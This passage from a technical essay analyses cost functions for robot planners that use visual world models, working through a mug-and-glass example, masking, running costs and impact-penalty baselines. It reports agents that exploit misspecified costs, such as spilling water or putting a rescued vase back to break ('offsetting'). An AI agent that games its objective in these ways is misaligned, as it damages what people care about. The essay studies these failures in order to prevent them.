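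When the target was a single cube, the resulting plans could use the other cubes to push it. The masked cost doesn't penalize this because it doesn't include where the other cubes end up. This is a resourceful way to move wooden cubes on a board, but if one of the cubes were a glass of water, the same cost could lead the planner to push with it too.

| Outcome on the invented tabletop | Wrong patches | Whole image | Start–goal comparison, unchanged patches × 5 | Mask on the mug |
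|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug left at the wrong end | 12 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Arm not where it was in the photograph | 40 | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone left on the table, absent from the photograph | 2 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Glass slid to a new place | 4 | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Glass knocked out of view | 2 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0 |

Masking removes the unintended requirements on the arm and the phone, but it also removes the penalty of 0.016 or 0.008 for disturbing the glass. Though small, that penalty was the only part of the cost that favoured leaving the glass alone. A plan that sweeps the glass to the floor now has the same cost as plan A, which carries the mug round the glass, if both leave the mug in the same place.

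Khorrambakht and colleagues observed that masking improved planning, but for the cubes they show example plans and no success rates. Liu and Ding's results are less encouraging. They applied masks to the patch embeddings and planned 21 placement tasks with a perfect simulator, once with the arm hidden from the images and once with it visible. These are the results with the encoder DINOv3:

| Cost | Solved, arm hidden | Solved, arm visible |
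|---|---|---|
| All patches | 8 | 3 |
| Patches where the object should be | 8 | 2 |
| Patches where the object is | 2 | 3 |
| Both sets of patches | 3 | 1 |
| Object's patches averaged into one embedding | 9 | 5 |
| Distance between the centres of the two masks | 9 | 8 |
| True distance from the simulator | 15 | 15 |

Comparing patch by patch inside a mask fails because, until an object such as the mug overlaps its target, the patches at the target show bare table and look the same however far away the object is. The mask limits the comparison to the relevant region, but the planner still can't use the result to work out which way to move the object.

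Dropping patches to save time can accidentally mask parts of the scene. *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026) averages the cost over the patches it keeps. If it keeps 64 patches, including all 12 that the mug affects and none that the glass affects, a misplaced mug adds 0.19 to the cost and a misplaced glass adds nothing.

One way to restore the missing protection is to compare the mug with the goal image and everything else with the starting image. The bowl and the phone would then count as correctly placed where they started. This adds a simple impact penalty to the masked cost, which raises the question of what to compare the rest of the room with when it changes by itself.

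### Several pictures of the finished table

A set of photographs can show which details matter better than a single one. Somebody could photograph the finished table ten times, with the mug always in its new place and the arm, the bowl and the phone somewhere different in each shot. The planner could then give less weight to patches that vary:

$$C(z) = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256} \frac{\lVert z_i - \mu_i \rVert^2 / D}{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

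Here $\mu_i$ is the average embedding of patch $i$ across the photographs, $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a patch with a variance of 0.45 gets a weight of 2, while a patch that never varies gets a weight of 20. The glass stood still in all ten pictures, so each of its patches would count ten times as much as a patch in the region where the arm kept moving. The folds in the tablecloth would also get this higher weight unless the photographer thought to disturb them between pictures.

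Weighting each patch can't separate an object's position from its condition, so it can't represent a goal such as "anywhere on the table, but full and standing". Suppose the photographer moves the glass between shots because it can stand anywhere on the table. The patches around it then vary and lose weight, and the planner has less reason to keep the glass upright.

Averaging also fails when there are two acceptable outcomes. If the mug may stand on the left or on the right, the average embedding matches neither arrangement. Measuring the distance to the closest photograph solves that problem, but then the planner has to match the incidental details of that photograph again.

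In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried both options on simulated bodies. They took 1, 10 or 50 example states from a skilled performance, then rewarded similarity to either the average example or the closest one. For a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, the skilled performance scored 13,361. With 10 examples, the average method scored 12,829 and the closest-example method scored −80. More examples didn't reliably help, since 1 example gave 12,443 and 50 gave 11,616. On balancing a pendulum, where a perfect score is 1,000, both methods scored 6 or less.

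Neither method gives less weight to features that vary, and the bodies had nothing nearby to knock over. The results are therefore evidence about combining examples, with little bearing on protecting a glass. *Cleanly-DINO* uses multiple demonstrations more selectively, by fitting a projection that keeps the embedding dimensions relevant to the task. If every demonstration contained a full glass, the projection would probably drop a dimension that distinguishes full glasses from empty ones.

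### Learning the cost from experience

A designer can train the cost function instead of setting its weights by hand. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a small adapter network that transforms the patch embeddings before the planner compares them. They used the order of frames as the training signal, since later frames in a successful run should usually get a lower cost than earlier ones. Training needed only a record of which runs reached the goal and starting positions that moved gradually further away. Failed runs supplied extra comparisons.

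The adapter raised the success rate from 54% to 98% in a simulated room divided by a wall, and from 82% to 96% in a small maze. Each scene contained only a ball, its goal and some walls, so the experiments couldn't show whether such a cost function preserves anything else.

A network trained on the order of frames in successful runs may not learn to penalize a tipped glass. If the robot tips the glass in most of those runs, the tipped glass appears mainly in the later frames, so the network learns to treat it as a sign of progress. If the robot never tips the glass, the training data contains no example of a tipped one, so nothing teaches the network to penalize it. People would have to supply examples of damage and label them as bad, which they could do only for damage that somebody had thought of in advance.

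Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a similar function on videos of human demonstrations in which the robot pushed a T-shaped object, with the start and goal frames as extra inputs. In 100 trials simulated in the world model, the robot brought the object to within 2.5 cm of its target 69% of the time with this function, compared with 52% with a reward based on the object's measured position. Careful demonstrators may have kept other things out of the way, but a function trained to recognise progress doesn't necessarily learn to reward that care.

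Learned cost functions can also be unreliable. Sakib and colleagues tested one that estimates travel time, and it solved none of their six object tasks because the time the arm needed made up most of the estimate. Another, trained on states the planner had visited, averaged 68% success after two rounds of training, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25% between the first round and the second. When a learned world model replaced the perfect simulator, success fell to nearly zero.

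Liu and Ding trained their cost function to measure distance in metres. An object held by a robot moves with the gripper, so the joint angles show how far the object has moved. Their system, DOCK, learned from about 404,000 image pairs labelled this way to estimate an object's position from its image patches. The planner then minimised the distance between the object's predicted and goal positions. With the arm hidden, it solved 15 of the 21 placement tasks, the same number as when it used the true distance. With the arm visible, it solved 12 using DINOv3 and 9 using V-JEPA 2. In unfamiliar kitchens with the arm visible, it solved no more than 3 of the 9 or 10 tasks in each set.

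Measuring distance in metres stops visible area from determining how much a change counts, at least for the target. But DOCK's cost function depends only on the target, so, like a mask, it misses changes to everything else. A designer could measure the position of every object on the table, but would then have to decide how much moving the glass a centimetre matters compared with moving the mug a centimetre.

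### What people have already taken care of

The starting scene offers some evidence of that value. If people have used a table for weeks and a fragile glass still stands on it, they have probably been careful with the glass. Shah and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It considers what a person might have wanted, and asks how likely the present scene would be in each case:

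$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which the robot starts, $\tau$ is a possible history of states and actions, and $\theta$ is a list of weights the person attaches to features such as the number of broken vases. The method assumes people usually choose actions that serve their preferences but sometimes make mistakes. It searches for the $\theta$ that makes the starting state most probable.

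Suppose people have reached across the table ten times, and someone indifferent to the glass would knock it over and leave it lying there half the time. If they were all indifferent, the probability that the glass would still be standing is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. If they were careful, it would almost certainly still be standing. The upright glass therefore favours carefulness by about 1,000 to 1, however few patches it covers. A crack in the ceiling is evidence for neither, because nobody at the table could have affected it.

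*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice people made without meaning to communicate anything. In its example, a robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. A spotless carpet would suggest that people have been walking around it.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where a person called Alice had been active before the robot arrived. When her instructions mentioned only a door, the robot still avoided a vase on the way. In another room, where a toy train ran around a track, a robot penalized for any difference from the starting state immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP assigned no value to the train's position and a negative value to breaking it, so the robot walked around the train.

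The method can also recognise a change that people want. In a variant where the train needed batteries, the train was running and one battery was missing, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. The robot then fetched the remaining battery, although its instructions didn't mention the train. RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because using them up looks nearly the same as wanting to get rid of them.

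RLSP failed to protect a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route. She would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave it almost no value, and the robot broke it. When RLSP was given less information and considered every possible starting point for Alice, some of the possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. In a real room, the same weakness would affect a glass on a high shelf that only the robot's arm comes near.

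The inferred preferences may also favour leaving the mug at its end of the table, because it too has been standing there safely. This difficulty is especially serious with a goal image, which does not separate the task from the conditions to be maintained. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to the specified one and tune the balance by hand. They suggest that future methods might separate the task Alice was pursuing from the conditions she maintained throughout.

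RLSP requires hand-written features and exact knowledge of how the world behaves, and it sums over every possible history. Lindner and colleagues developed its successor, Deep RLSP, which replaces the hand-written features with learned ones. It trains one network to predict the previous action and another to predict the previous state, then uses them to step backwards from the observed scene and sample plausible histories. Deep RLSP learned from a single state to balance the simulated cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over. Rewarding similarity to the average example worked better for running backwards but couldn't reproduce the balancing.

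The networks that simulate backwards in time were hard to train, and the method assumes that a single person produced the scene. It also can't infer an owner's preferences from a room that is messy because the owner has been too busy to tidy it. With features supplied by hand, Deep RLSP reproduced RLSP's successes in the grid worlds, including the one with the vase. Lindner and colleagues mention avoiding side effects in more complex settings only as a possible use, so their work doesn't show that a planner can already infer the value of a glass from a photograph of a table.

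### Changes that the robot did not make

People can change the scene while a robot works. Suppose somebody picks up the glass and drinks from it. The goal image still shows a glass on the table, so two patches of the current image no longer match it. The planner could reduce the mismatch by taking the glass from the person's hand or by fetching another from the cupboard.

Replanning doesn't solve this problem, because the planner still has to choose which picture to compare the rest of the table with. If it uses the picture from before the job, it treats every change people have made since then as damage to repair. If it uses the latest picture, it treats its own accidents, such as a glass the arm has just tipped over, as part of the scene to preserve.

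The planner needs evidence about who caused a change. A force sensor that registers a knock would help, as would video of a person's hand on the glass. The planner could also use the world model to predict what would have happened had the robot done nothing, which is the idea behind the inaction baseline.

That prediction has to be good, and learned models struggle with scenes that contain other moving or unfamiliar things. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes how objects that were rare in a model's training can make it predict things that won't happen, which leads to a bad choice of plan. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) reports tests of several planners in three simulated environments, with increasing numbers of moving objects that resembled the target. Success fell substantially when the planners had trained without such distractions,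 and training with the same number of them didn't reliably restore it.

*World Models with Configurable Perception* proposes selecting what is relevant to the task before the model predicts anything. This makes planning more robust, but it puts the mask inside the world model. If the mask leaves out the glass, the planner has no prediction about the glass, and adding a penalty for spilling it would have no effect.

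## Charging for the path as well as the end

The water in plan C spills partway through the job. If the world model includes the glass, the planner will have predicted that the glass would fall before it chose the plan. The prediction makes no difference, because a terminal cost uses only the last embedding. The obvious remedy is to penalize what happens along the way as well.

### Terminal and running costs

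In model-predictive control, the general form of a plan's cost is a terminal cost plus a sum of running costs:

$$J(a_{1:T}) = D(\hat z_T, z_g) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j w_j\, c_j(\hat z_{t-1}, a_t, \hat z_t)$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the predicted embedding after action $t$, $\hat z_0$ is the embedding of the current view, and $D$ is the distance to the goal image's embedding $z_g$. Each $c_j$ is a running cost, such as the distance the hand moves in one step, and the designer sets its weight $w_j$. If every weight is zero, the objective is only the distance to the goal image.

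Adding a running cost takes little extra computation. The world model already predicts every intermediate embedding in order to predict the last one, and the cross-entropy method needs only one number for each candidate plan, however complicated the formula that produces it.

A planner that looks one action ahead predicts only one state, which is also the last, so running costs matter more for planners that look further ahead.

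Running costs also apply only at the moments the world model predicts. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC on four frames per second, so its predictions are a quarter of a second apart. If a glass wobbles and settles between two predicted frames, a running cost computed from those frames won't include the wobble.

### What to charge for

The simplest running cost sums the distance to the goal image over all the steps. It penalizes a tipped glass for as long as the glass is visibly out of place, but it also penalizes every step before the mug arrives, so it rewards haste, which is risky near a full glass. On the invented tabletop, a mug in the wrong place adds 0.047 per step. A tipped glass adds 0.016, if it makes as many patches wrong as a misplaced glass does. The planner would therefore leave the glass on its side for two steps if that got the mug into place one step sooner.

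Penalizing the size of each action discourages long, sudden movements. If the penalty is the square of the distance in centimetres, one movement of 10 cm adds 100 and two of 5 cm add 50 together, so the penalty favours spreading a movement out. It is calculated from the planner's own actions, so it doesn't depend on the world model's accuracy. But a slow nudge of 2 cm can tip a glass, and the detour in plan A may have a higher penalty than a straight path through the glass.

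Path length in embedding space is the sum of the distances between consecutive predicted embeddings. Pushing the glass aside and putting it back both add to this length, but so does every movement of the arm. Since the arm dominated the embedding distances in Sakib and colleagues' simulations, a penalty on path length would probably measure mostly how much the arm moves.

The most direct charge is for departures from the starting scene in regions that should not change. If $K$ is the set of patches to protect, the charge at step $t$ is

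$$c(\hat z_t) = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i \in K} \lVert \hat z_{t,i} - z_{0,i} \rVert^2 / D_e$$

where $z_{0,i}$ is patch $i$ of the starting scene and $D_e$ is the number of values per patch. A glass that falls and stands up again adds to this cost while it is down. But an arm passing in front of the glass changes the same patches. If it hides both of the glass's patches for three steps, it adds 6/256, or 0.023, more than ten times the difference in terminal cost between plans A and C. Tracking the glass's position avoids most of these false alarms, although the tracker has to cope while the glass is hidden.

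| Running cost | What it penalizes | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal image at every step | Visible disorder, for as long as it lasts | Rewards haste; weighs objects by visible area |
| Size of each action | Long or sudden movements | Gentle damage; discourages careful detours |
| Path length in embedding space | Visible movement, even if later reversed | Mostly measures the arm |
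| Departure from the start in protected patches | Temporary changes to the things protected | Mistakes a passing arm for a change; ignores everything outside the protected patches |
| Movement of a tracked object | The object's movement, even if later reversed | Changes of condition, such as a crack; objects nobody tracks |

None of these costs can penalize damage that leaves no trace in any predicted frame. A running cost can penalize the fall that caused the puddle on the floor, but not the puddle itself.

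### What current planners add up

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared encoders, predictors, training methods and search algorithms for planners of this family. They note that the planning cost could depend on all the intermediate predictions, but they use only the last prediction. The May 2026 revision keeps this choice, and its planning appendix gives the same last-step cost for both the cross-entropy method and an alternative search algorithm. For some simulated tasks, they add a term for the robot's own position, with a weight of 0.1, which also applies only to the last prediction.

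The world model doesn't require this choice. Terver and colleagues point out that training doesn't involve the planning cost, so a designer can choose any function of the embeddings afterwards. Their planners predict three or six steps ahead. In PushT and two navigation tasks, each predicted step covers five actions, and the planner executes all 30 actions before it observes the scene again. In a scene with a glass, a plan of that length would leave plenty of time for side effects, such as knocking the glass over.

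EB-JEPA, a small teaching library, uses a running cost. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) define the cost of a plan as the distance to the goal summed over every predicted step. They tested it on Two Rooms, a simulated navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal and may have to go round a randomly placed wall.

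The planner succeeded in 97% of trials with the summed cost and 89% when it scored only the last state, averaged over 180 trials each. The search algorithm was a relative of the cross-entropy method that gives better candidates exponentially more weight. The cross-entropy method itself reached 96% with the summed cost. The advantage of summing is slightly surprising, because the best route can first lead away from the goal, and a summed distance penalizes that. The researchers' explanation is that summing encourages efficient paths and makes the planner less vulnerable to errors that build up over a long prediction.

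The two rooms contain nothing to break. The experiment is evidence that a summed distance can help a planner reach its goal, but summing also encourages the planner to finish quickly, and that preference would count against plan A.

### Limits that planners already have

V-JEPA 2-AC's planner puts a hard limit on the size of each action. Assran and colleagues allowed movements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones were unlike most of the training data. They describe the limit as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, which would allow at most 7.5 cm in any direction. The 13 cm figure instead fits a limit of 7.5 cm along each of three axes, since $7.5\sqrt{3} \approx 13$. Terver and colleagues found a limit of 0.1 in the code and adopted it because it improved planning.

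Such a limit keeps the robot's movements similar to those the world model was trained on. If the robot replans after each action, it also takes a new picture at least every 13 cm. But a 13 cm movement is more than enough to knock over a glass, and 18 such movements add up to over 2 m.

Prediction accuracy alone doesn't keep actions moderate. Terver and colleagues trained two kinds of predictor for the Wall navigation task that differed in how they received the action as input. Their prediction losses were identical, but planning with one occasionally produced very large actions, while planning with the other consistently produced moderate ones. A penalty on action size would at least favour the smaller of two actions with equally good predicted endings.

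Sub-goal images restrict the path in a different way. For picking up and placing an object, Assran and colleagues gave the planner three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and finally in place. The planner worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps, switching automatically. If a longer-horizon planner scored a whole plan against such pictures, its cost would be

$$D(\hat z_{4}, g_1) + D(\hat z_{14}, g_2) + D(\hat z_{18}, g_3)$$

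This is a running cost that applies at three of the 18 steps. If the glass is upright in all three pictures, a plan that has it lying down at step 4 or step 14 incurs a penalty. Between those steps, the planner could still tip the glass over and set it upright again without penalty.

Using more pictures shortens the gaps between them, but someone has to stage each one. The pictures can also specify a particular route. For example, a picture of the arm carrying the mug on the far side of the glass specifies plan A fairly directly. The arm's pose is a nuisance in the final image, but here it is useful information.

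The two-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* doesn't offer the same protection. It chooses its own intermediate targets because they lead to the goal, and these targets are embeddings that no person has inspected.

### A penalty that cancels itself

Suppose the designer decides to track the glass. Let $d_t$ be the distance, in metres, between the glass's position at step $t$ and its starting position. It seems natural to charge for the change in this displacement at each step, $d_t - d_{t-1}$. Added up over a plan, however, almost everything cancels:

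$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_t - d_{t-1}) = (d_1 - d_0) + (d_2 - d_1) + \dots + (d_T - d_{T-1}) = d_T - d_0$$

This sum telescopes. Since $d_0$ is zero, the total is the final displacement, so the designer's running cost is equivalent to a terminal cost.

In plan B, the arm pushes the glass 20 cm aside and later brings it back. The first movement adds 0.20 to the penalty and the second subtracts 0.20, so the total is zero. In plan C, the centre of the glass moves 10 cm as it tips and 10 cm back as the arm sets it upright, so the total is also zero. Both plans therefore have the same penalty as leaving the glass alone.

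The same thing happens whenever the charge for a step is the change in some function's value over that step. A reward for progress, defined as the reduction in distance to the goal image at each step, adds up to the total reduction, so it ranks plans exactly as the terminal cost does. Researchers have used a disturbance penalty of this form to train simulated robots in ManipulaTHOR, a household simulator.

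Discounting weakens the cancellation a little. Reinforcement learning often multiplies the charge at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. With $d_0 = 0$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(d_t - d_{t-1}) = \gamma^{T-1}d_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}d_t$$

The last term does add a penalty at each step, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ its weight is only 0.01. If plan B moves the glass at step 2 and returns it at step 12, the remaining penalty is about 0.019, although the glass has travelled 0.40. The planner can reduce this penalty further by returning the glass sooner.

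Designers can test for this trap by working out the penalty for moving an object away and back. If the answer is zero without discounting, the penalty will miss every disturbance that the robot reverses. Three alternatives pass the test:

- **Total movement**, $\sum_t |d_t - d_{t-1}|$, counts every change as positive.
- **Greatest displacement**, $\max_t d_t$, charges for the furthest the glass ever gets from its starting place.
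- **Increases only**, $\sum_t \max(0,\, d_t - d_{t-1})$, charges for moving the glass away and gives no refund for bringing it back.

| What happens to the glass | Signed changes | Total movement | Greatest displacement | Increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plan A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushed 20 cm aside and returned (plan B) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tipped and set upright (plan C) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
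| Pushed 20 cm aside and left there | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pushed 20 cm aside and returned, twice | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A penalty on total movement also penalizes repairs. Once the arm has pushed the glass aside, moving it back adds another $0.20w$, where $w$ is the penalty's weight, while leaving it there adds 0.016 to the terminal cost, so the planner leaves the glass where it is if $w$ is above about 0.08. Total movement also accumulates tracking errors. If the estimated position jumps by 5 mm at each of 30 steps, a glass that never moved is recorded as having moved 0.15 m.

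Greatest displacement is much less sensitive to jitter, but after one shove, further shoves of the same size add no penalty. Counting only the increases in $d_t$ penalizes each shove and lets the robot tidy up without penalty, which is closer to what most owners would want. However, it also accumulates some jitter, and it misses movement in a circle around the starting point because $d_t$ stays the same. Total movement can avoid that problem if it is calculated by adding up the distances between consecutive positions.

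### Choosing the weight

With total movement as the penalty, the cost of a plan on the tabletop is its terminal cost plus $w$ times the distance the glass travels:

| Plan | Formula | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.005$ | $w = 0.05$ | $w = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.047$ | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| A, round the glass | $0.010$ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B, glass pushed aside and returned | $0.010 + 0.40w$ | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
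| C, glass tipped and set upright | $0.008 + 0.20w$ | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.048 |

Plan A beats plan C when $0.010 < 0.008 + 0.20w$, that is, when $w$ exceeds 0.01. Above that, the planner carries the mug round the glass, and raising the weight further does no harm as long as the detour is available. This is the best case for a running cost, because a careful plan exists and scores only slightly worse than the careless one, so a small weight is enough to make the planner choose it.

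Now suppose a stack of books blocks the detour. Plan C beats doing nothing when $0.008 + 0.20w < 0.047$, or $w < 0.195$. Above that, the robot leaves the mug where it is. At a weight of 0.05, which was enough to protect the glass when the detour was open, the planner now spills the water.

No positive weight can put plan B ahead of plan C, because plan B has a higher terminal cost and moves the glass twice as far. Yet if the glass is only a glass of water on a table, most people would choose plan B, since the glass ends up full and in its old place. Charging for the greatest displacement, or only for increases, gives the same order. Either method halves the charge for both plans, which doubles the two thresholds to 0.02 and 0.39.

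The ranking of the plans depends on how far the glass moves. If a 5 cm push were enough to clear the way, the glass in plan B would travel a total of 0.10 m. With the detour blocked, plan B would then beat plan C for weights above 0.02 and beat doing nothing for weights below 0.37. The water would be safe, but only because the harmless movement was shorter. The important difference is that the robot can put the glass back but not the water, and distance doesn't measure that. A penalty for tilting the glass would also separate the plans, but only if someone had thought to include it.

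The weight is easier to choose if one reads it as the improvement in terminal cost that the planner requires for each metre the glass moves. Moving the mug by plan A or B improves the terminal cost by 0.037, so at $w = 0.10$ the planner would accept up to 37 cm of glass movement for the same improvement. A designer who finds that unacceptable can raise the weight before the robot starts. But the same weight applies to a full glass and an empty one, and allowing 37 cm of movement makes little sense near the edge of a table.

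### Replanning from a damaged scene

Replanning can also defeat a running cost, if the software resets the starting scene to the latest picture, accidents included.

If the arm tips the glass by mistake, the next plan starts with the glass on its side, so the glass's displacement is zero again. Setting it upright moves its centre 10 cm and adds a penalty of $0.10w$ under any of the three penalties, while leaving it down adds only 0.016 to the terminal cost. The planner therefore leaves the glass on its side when $w$ is above about 0.16.

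The penalties differ in how much they depend on the reference picture. A penalty on total movement, measured between consecutive positions, needs no reference, but it also penalizes putting the glass back. A penalty on only the increases in displacement needs the original position, because without it, bringing the glass back can't be distinguished from pushing it away. A penalty on the greatest displacement needs both the original position and the furthest the glass has been from it since the job began.

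A tolerance makes the problem worse. Suppose the designer ignores displacements below 1 cm so that tracking errors aren't penalized. If the reference resets at each of 18 plans, the arm can push the glass just under 1 cm per plan, almost 18 cm in total, without any penalty.

The planner should therefore save the first picture and a record of each protected object's position, and use both throughout the job. The goal image already provides a fixed reference for the terminal cost, since it doesn't change when the robot has an accident. Saving the first picture brings back the problem of people moving things while the robot works, but the planner will still account for damage the robot has already done.

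### Breakage that the world model doesn't predict

A running cost multiplies a weight by a predicted disturbance. If the world model predicts that the glass will stay upright, this cost is zero whatever the weight.

There is good reason to expect such errors, because V-JEPA 2-AC has probably had few examples of breaking glass to learn from. Its training recordings include failed attempts, but people steering a robot arm presumably try not to smash things.

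World models make mistakes even about contact that is common in their training data. Terver and colleagues describe a simulated bin-picking task in which the model predicted that the arm would pick up the object, but when the arm carried out the first half of the plan, it moved to the target without the object. On videos of a real Franka arm, the most common failure was poor prediction of interactions with objects. A model that gets grasping wrong can't be trusted to predict less common effects of contact, such as a chipped rim.

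The weakness may not show in pictures decoded from a model's predictions. Terver and colleagues found and fixed an error in the code for one of V-JEPA 2-AC's training losses, then retrained the model. The retrained version planned much better than the public one on their test with real robot videos, although the pictures decoded from the two models' predictions looked very similar.

The planner can also underestimate the penalty when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose that a certain nudge topples the glass one time in ten, and that along some direction of the embedding a standing glass is 0 and a fallen one is 1. These world models give a single prediction for each action. Training on squared error, as Terver and colleagues do, pushes that prediction towards the average outcome, 0.1, which corresponds to no real scene. They acknowledge this limitation. The squared-distance penalty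 for that prediction is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, while the average penalty over many real nudges would be $0.1 \times 1^2 = 0.1$, ten times as large.

V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on absolute error, which pushes a prediction towards the median rather than the mean. If nine nudges out of ten leave the glass standing, the median is 0, so an ideally trained model would predict no fall and the planner would treat the nudge as safe. Real embeddings are messier than this one-dimensional example, but the error is in the same direction, so the model underpredicts the rare accidents that a penalty for damage is supposed to prevent.

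Errors can also grow with each predicted step. Terver and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified predictor. If each step adds an error of at most $\delta$ and the predictor can magnify existing errors by a factor of up to $\Lambda$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

for any $\Lambda$ other than 1. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\Lambda = 1.5$, the bound is 0.001 after one step and about 0.021 after six. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a charge for a disturbance in the next second deserves more trust than one for a disturbance at the end of a long plan.

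Replanning helps with errors of this kind when the robot can recover from them. If the arm misses the mug, the next picture shows where the mug is and the planner tries again. Replanning doesn't help when the arm knocks over the glass, because the next picture comes too late to prevent it.

One workaround is to penalize something that the world model predicts better than breakage. Terver and colleagues' planners were more reliable at moving an arm to a position than at handling objects, and the robot can measure where its own hand is. The designer could therefore penalize bringing the hand within, say, 5 cm of the glass. This penalty doesn't require predicting what would happen to the glass, so it would apply even to a nudge whose consequences the model gets wrong. It would also apply to plan B, which has to bring the hand near the glass to push it aside.

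## Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

A penalty on the distance the glass travels ranks plan C, which loses the water, ahead of plan B, which loses nothing. A better penalty would depend on what the robot has made impossible, without needing a list of everything on the table that could be harmed. Impact penalties are the best-known attempt at this. They penalize an agent for how far its actions move the world from a baseline, such as the starting state or the result of doing nothing.

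Somebody has to define that baseline, as Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated it as one of two separate choices. The other is the deviation measure, the formula that turns the difference between two states into a number. Their agents learn by trial and error to collect as much as possible of

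$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after action $a_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A planner that minimises a cost would add the penalty instead of subtracting it.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works well in a room where nothing moves except the robot. Krakovna and colleagues built a small computer game called Sushi to show what can go wrong when other things move too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square along after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, which takes the same number of moves whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt. Eating the sushi permanently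 changes the world from its starting state. An agent with this baseline avoids the penalty for that change by taking the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal incurs no penalty. But in a second game, a vase is on the belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

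*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent it. This baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, from the state the agent has already reached. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it lifts the vase off, and no further penalty for leaving the vase alone afterwards.

Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation in which the agent does nothing after the action. The penalty then depends on how this simulation differs from one in which the agent does nothing instead of taking the action.

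Rollouts can still leave an agent with no reason to prevent a delayed side effect of its own action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout for opening the door includes the broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase breaks by default, and closing the door would not cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. If the inaction baseline runs from the start of the job, the vase is intact in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close the door.

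Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is welcome because it protects the vase by undoing a merely instrumental change, the opening of the door. Rescuing the vase from the belt was the intended change, so undoing that defeats the purpose. None of the three baselines distinguishes these cases. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in the earlier paper and inaction from the start in the 2020 one.

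More recent work has not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the designer or an existing policy determine the reference action, and penalizes the rate of harm relative to that action rather than change in general.

### How to measure the deviation

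Most of the measures depend on reachability, whether or how quickly the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. When $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.904, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. When $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability any policy can achieve of ever getting from $x$ to $y$.

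**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

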